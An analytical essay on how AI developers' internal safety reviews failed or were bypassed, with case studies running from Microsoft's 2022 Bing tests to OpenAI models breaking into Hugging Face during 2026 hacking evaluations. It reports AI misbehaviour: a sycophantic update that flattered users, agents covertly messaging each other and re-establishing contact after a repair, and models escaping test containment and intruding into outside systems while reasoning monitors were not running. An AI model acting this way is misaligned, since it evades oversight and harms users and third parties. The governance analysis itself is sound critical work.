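OpenAI had a similar experience the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Here we know who objected and that OpenAI changed its plan reluctantly. Most of the internal cases lack that kind of evidence, but this objection came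 from outside the company.

Anthropic also disclosed in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security. It has not published the model's name, the length of the delay or the cost. The delay was expensive if the company had no other work for the chips it had set aside. It is hard to credit safety governance for the delay, though, because stolen weights would hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public.

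Anthropic's most far-reaching step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models. The decision-maker is known, but he is the chief executive, so the pause does not show that anyone could have stopped him. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic accepted that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, and six days after Axios reported that some staff wanted to stop training new models. Either could have influenced him. By early December the pause had lasted less than a week, which was too little time to show its drawbacks or what would end it.

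Companies choose which of these decisions to publicise. OpenAI announced the Astra restrictions itself and put Jain forward to explain the GPT-6.1 decision, while the two delays that Kolter's committee requested became public because a court questioned him. Other committees may have delayed models, and executives may have overruled objections, without anyone outside knowing, so the known cases can't show how often internal governance succeeds.

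### Should a company hold this decision at all?

Jackson, writing in Transformer, thought OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 and deserved credit for it, but he called it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. Whoever has the best model on the market gains customers, so a company that holds a model back gives up business. He also doubted OpenAI because it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He feared that rivals trying to catch up, such as Google and Meta, had an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns. He wanted regulation under which governments assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

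Altman opposes mandatory government approval of AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported in June that he would instead ask Congress to expand the Commerce Department's testing programme by adding scientists who specialise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The department already tests models with OpenAI and Anthropic. His proposal would give officials better information but no power to refuse a release. This suits Altman, whose company would otherwise need their permission, although more expert testers would be useful under either system.

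A stronger objection is that governments may decide badly. In September Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". An approval office might approve everything under a president with that view, or block models for political reasons under a different one. The June interventions showed that the US government can act quickly, but not that it had a settled method. SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear what the vetting of GPT-5.6 customers would involve or how long it would take. In August, Axios found that the administration's planned review process still did not define how much national risk was enough to matter.

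Approval at release would also come too late for some of the most important decisions. OpenAI paused its training and restarted its largest run on 28 August before it released Astra, and its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A regulator would have needed access much earlier to have a say in any of this, and the developer would still need people who could stop a training run.

Jackson's point about rivals is harder to answer because a company's own process binds only that company. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, US law would not have stopped a competitor from releasing a model with the same faults the following week.

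## When has a model gone ahead despite objections or without review?

Five cases are public in enough detail to study, and all involve OpenAI's models. More is known about OpenAI because its former employees have talked to reporters, Elon Musk's lawsuit put its executives under oath, and the company has published frank accounts of two of its own mistakes. Staff at another developer could have skipped the same reviews without anyone outside finding out, so these cases don't show that OpenAI's record is the worst.

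### Microsoft's tests in India, 2022

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a process for their joint Deployment Safety Board to review new frontier models before release. According to Microsoft's 2023 summit response, staff prepared detailed files for each review on how the companies had identified, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

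Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that the first product based on GPT-4 had passed a review in early 2023 by a predecessor of the safety board. After the article appeared, he withdrew the denial and acknowledged that Microsoft had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, without prior review by the board. This confirms Kokotajlo's main claim, which he knew only from colleagues. His claim that the board then did nothing is still supported only by his own account.

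About a year and a half after the tests, Microsoft's spokesman did not know which model had answered its users. A review board can examine only what someone submits to it, so it depends on both companies keeping track of what they have made available to the public. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft also did not initially tell the public about the Indian tests.

One of OpenAI's independent directors also learned of the tests late, from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman had attended, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Windows Central summarised. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Journal's Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

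Microsoft then launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 against OpenAI's advice. OpenAI had warned that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers, according to another Journal report, relayed in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Users soon received incorrect answers. No serious harm from the Indian tests is known, and odd replies from a search engine are a small danger by the standards of a safety framework. But the companies had created the board for more dangerous models too, and Microsoft had bypassed it without anyone noticing at the time.

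The directors came to distrust Altman and dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that when Toner repeated her criticisms in 2024, OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding is compatible with her complaint, because a director can believe that a product is safe and still object to being told about approvals that nobody gave.

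In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit about a separate episode. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony seems to concern GPT-4 Turbo, which Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released without a safety review. Musk owns a competitor and his lawyer was arguing one side's case, but Murati was testifying under oath about her own conversation with Altman.

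The people at OpenAI who might have asked questions gained little influence afterwards. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of highly capable AI, testified for Musk's side in the same month. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, and that the company had moved from research towards commercial products. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. It offered the members other jobs, but she left because she saw none in which she could continue her work.

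By late 2023, Microsoft reported that the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. There is no public sign that either company changed the process because of what happened in India.

### One week to test GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and GPT-4o was the company's first major chance to apply it. Staff had to give the Safety Advisory Group a scorecard of the model's risks. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 to test new models thoroughly before releasing them.

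OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. The evaluators finished in a week, although employees complained. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

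A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, told the newspaper he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had anticipated the problem, and in April he had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the new version of GPT-4o produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

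The fallback was a good idea because executives would not have to choose between cancelling a public event and ignoring their own staff if the test results were bad. But it could work only if one week of testing was long enough to find problems. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the findings. A committee with so little time can react to an alarming score, but it can't do much to check whether a reassuring one came from tests that were too easy.

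An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI had also initially held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model's overall risk as medium, which the framework allowed. The release may therefore have been the right decision, but the process would have worked badly if the model had been dangerous.

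Held said that OpenAI would allocate more time in future, but the promise does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten a fixed set of tests, but it helps less with open-ended probing, which can find problems nobody thought to test for.

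### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

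OpenAI described the decision in unusual detail in a post-mortem on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. ChatGPT updates normally went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and an A/B test, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This update scored well on the automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

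The company had to choose between these signals, and it launched. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. The post-mortem did not identify who made the decision.

The good scores were less independent of the model's training than they looked. When OpenAI trained the new version, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the reward favoured flattery and weakened the other training signals that had limited it. The A/B test then measured, in effect, whether users liked a model that OpenAI had trained to win their approval. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The expert testers were the only check that could have caught the fault, but they had no measurements to support their impression.

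OpenAI's rules did not require the decision-maker to defer to the testers. The Preparedness Framework, which the company had revised ten days earlier, covers severe harm from dangerous capabilities, not a model's personality. The testers raised their concerns, and someone with authority heard them, weighed the evidence, and made the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. The company also planned to test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early and announce even small updates, since it had not announced this one in advance.

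That is one of the more substantial reforms to follow any of the five cases, because it gives weight to the kind of evidence that was overruled. It may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's behaviour, which the 2025 rule would cover, but the company has not said whether it applied the rule.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

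OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 had taken effect five weeks earlier, so breaking a published framework could now lead to a fine.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. For models that reach the High level in cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse by customers. The misalignment safeguards are meant to contain a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI had not put them in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

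In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the requirement as applying only to models that combine strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and it judged that the model lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and the Safety Advisory Group had agreed with the judgement about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect ones.

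The critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who is also among the people behind Not For Private Gain, thought the text was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a weaker predecessor had already done very well on tests that measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete alone. It also argued that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

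OpenAI's reading is reasonable as an analysis of risk, since a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to cause a disaster on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI announced the interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. The company's leaders also appoint the members of the group that endorsed the interpretation. An employee who thought the safeguards were mandatory would have had to dispute the rule's meaning with the people who wrote it.

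This is the weakest of the five cases as evidence of a governance failure. There was a review, and no internal objection to the release is known. Seven months later the breach was still only alleged, and Not For Private Gain described it as something that "some have claimed". In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which contains fewer firm promises. No public evidence connects that decision with the dispute, but a company just accused of breaking a detailed rule has an obvious reason to prefer a vaguer one.

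### Decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

In the last case, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models, with no customer waiting for a product. Its staff had several chances to stop the tests before the models broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence of events mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
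|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks, which should have had no contact, were leaving messages for one another. It did not understand the significance. The messages began on 12 May |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a hacking evaluation, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it |
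| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

The judgement on 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight because staff had asked the models to hack, so suspicious activity might have seemed like the test working as intended. The public accounts do not reveal how senior the responders were, whether they passed their advice to an executive or whether anyone disagreed.

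Resuming on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI had seen unexplained messages between agents, suspicious activity and a server failure, all within two months. The repair on 4 July wiped the agents' message board only as a side effect, and within three days the agents had found another way to communicate. A longer stop would have delayed some research but would not have broken a promise to any customer.

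One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If staff had seen models misbehave in earlier tests without serious consequences, another incident may have looked routine. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before the loss of Columbia. They treated foam strikes as routine because foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and the crews had come home safely.

The rules gave the responders little help, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical, and OpenAI had not given any model that rating at the time. In March the company had described publicly how it monitored the coding agents its employees use, but its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The models under test therefore received less supervision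 than the ones staff used every day, even though they had fewer guardrails.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion. OpenAI has since called the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control. That description better fits the earlier events, which had given warning two months before the announcement.

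Very little is known about what reached the board. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but has not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures, the advice of 27 June or the decision to resume. Zico Kolter, its chair, receives the same information as the company's directors, which helps only if the information reaches them. It is also unclear whether restarting an internal test is one of the "safety and security" actions that the committee has the right to approve.

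In September, Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, asked the company to explain the committee's part in these decisions in the first annual mission report required by its agreements with the attorneys general. The group acknowledges that it does not know what the committee was told. It was still right to ask, because if the committee learned of the problem on 21 July, it could only have supervised the repairs.

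Anthropic and Meta models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain attributes those intrusions to an outside vendor's mistakes in configuring the test environments. By its account, only OpenAI had noticed its problem early, before any outside organisation was harmed. Better test environments might have prevented all three incidents, but a different decision in June could also have stopped OpenAI's.

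OpenAI changed more after this case than after any of the others. Besides pausing some training, it introduced the 30-minute rule for suspected breakouts and the alignment tests that its most capable models must pass before internal use. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about building more capable models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

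### Five ways for a review to fail

The cases failed at different points, and a remedy for one would have done little for another.

| Failure | Clearest example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The Indian tests of an early GPT-4 | A technical lock that keeps a model from users until the system holds a recorded approval |
| A rushed review | GPT-4o in May 2024 | A minimum testing period that starts when the final model is ready, with a launch date that moves if the model is late |
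| An overruled warning | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | A written answer to the objectors before launch, and a rule that their evidence can block it |
| A warning that apparently never reached a decision-maker | The advice of 27 June 2026 | A list of events that staff must report to a named executive and the board committee |
| A rule that did not cover internal use | The unmonitored hacking tests of 2026 | Monitoring and approval requirements that apply before a model's first risky test |

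Some cases belong in more than one row. Bing's public launch in 2023 counts as an overruled warning, although Microsoft says a review had approved the model. The Indian tests also count as a failure to inform the board, because OpenAI's directors heard about them by accident.

GPT-5.3-Codex does not fit any of the rows. OpenAI had a rule and a review, and the dispute was over what the rule meant. The side that wanted to release the model also decided how to interpret the rule. A company could avoid this by publishing its interpretation before it tests a model that might benefit, or by letting someone outside the company settle unclear cases. Anthropic has the same problem, because its Responsible Scaling Officer both approves models and interprets the policy.

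A missing review is probably the easiest failure to prevent. Software companies already use systems that block code from being published until a second person approves it, and a similar control for models would not depend on anyone remembering the rule. It would need to cover small experiments on real users, because an unreviewed model reached people in India through one. A minimum testing period is as easy to write down but much harder to keep to, because each extra week of testing gives competitors more time.

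It is less certain that a formal dissent procedure would have kept the April 2025 update from launching as it did. The testers could have put their unease in writing, and the decision-maker could have replied that the scores were good and launched anyway. But the reply would have had to address the testers' complaint, and whoever drafted it might have noticed that OpenAI had no test that could show whether the testers were right.

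The June 2026 advice is a different problem, because nobody involved seems to have thought they were making a major safety decision. Dissent procedures and board committees depend on someone to object or call a meeting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is better suited to this kind of failure because it does not depend on an objection, although the run that broke out on 20 September continued for hours after the alert.
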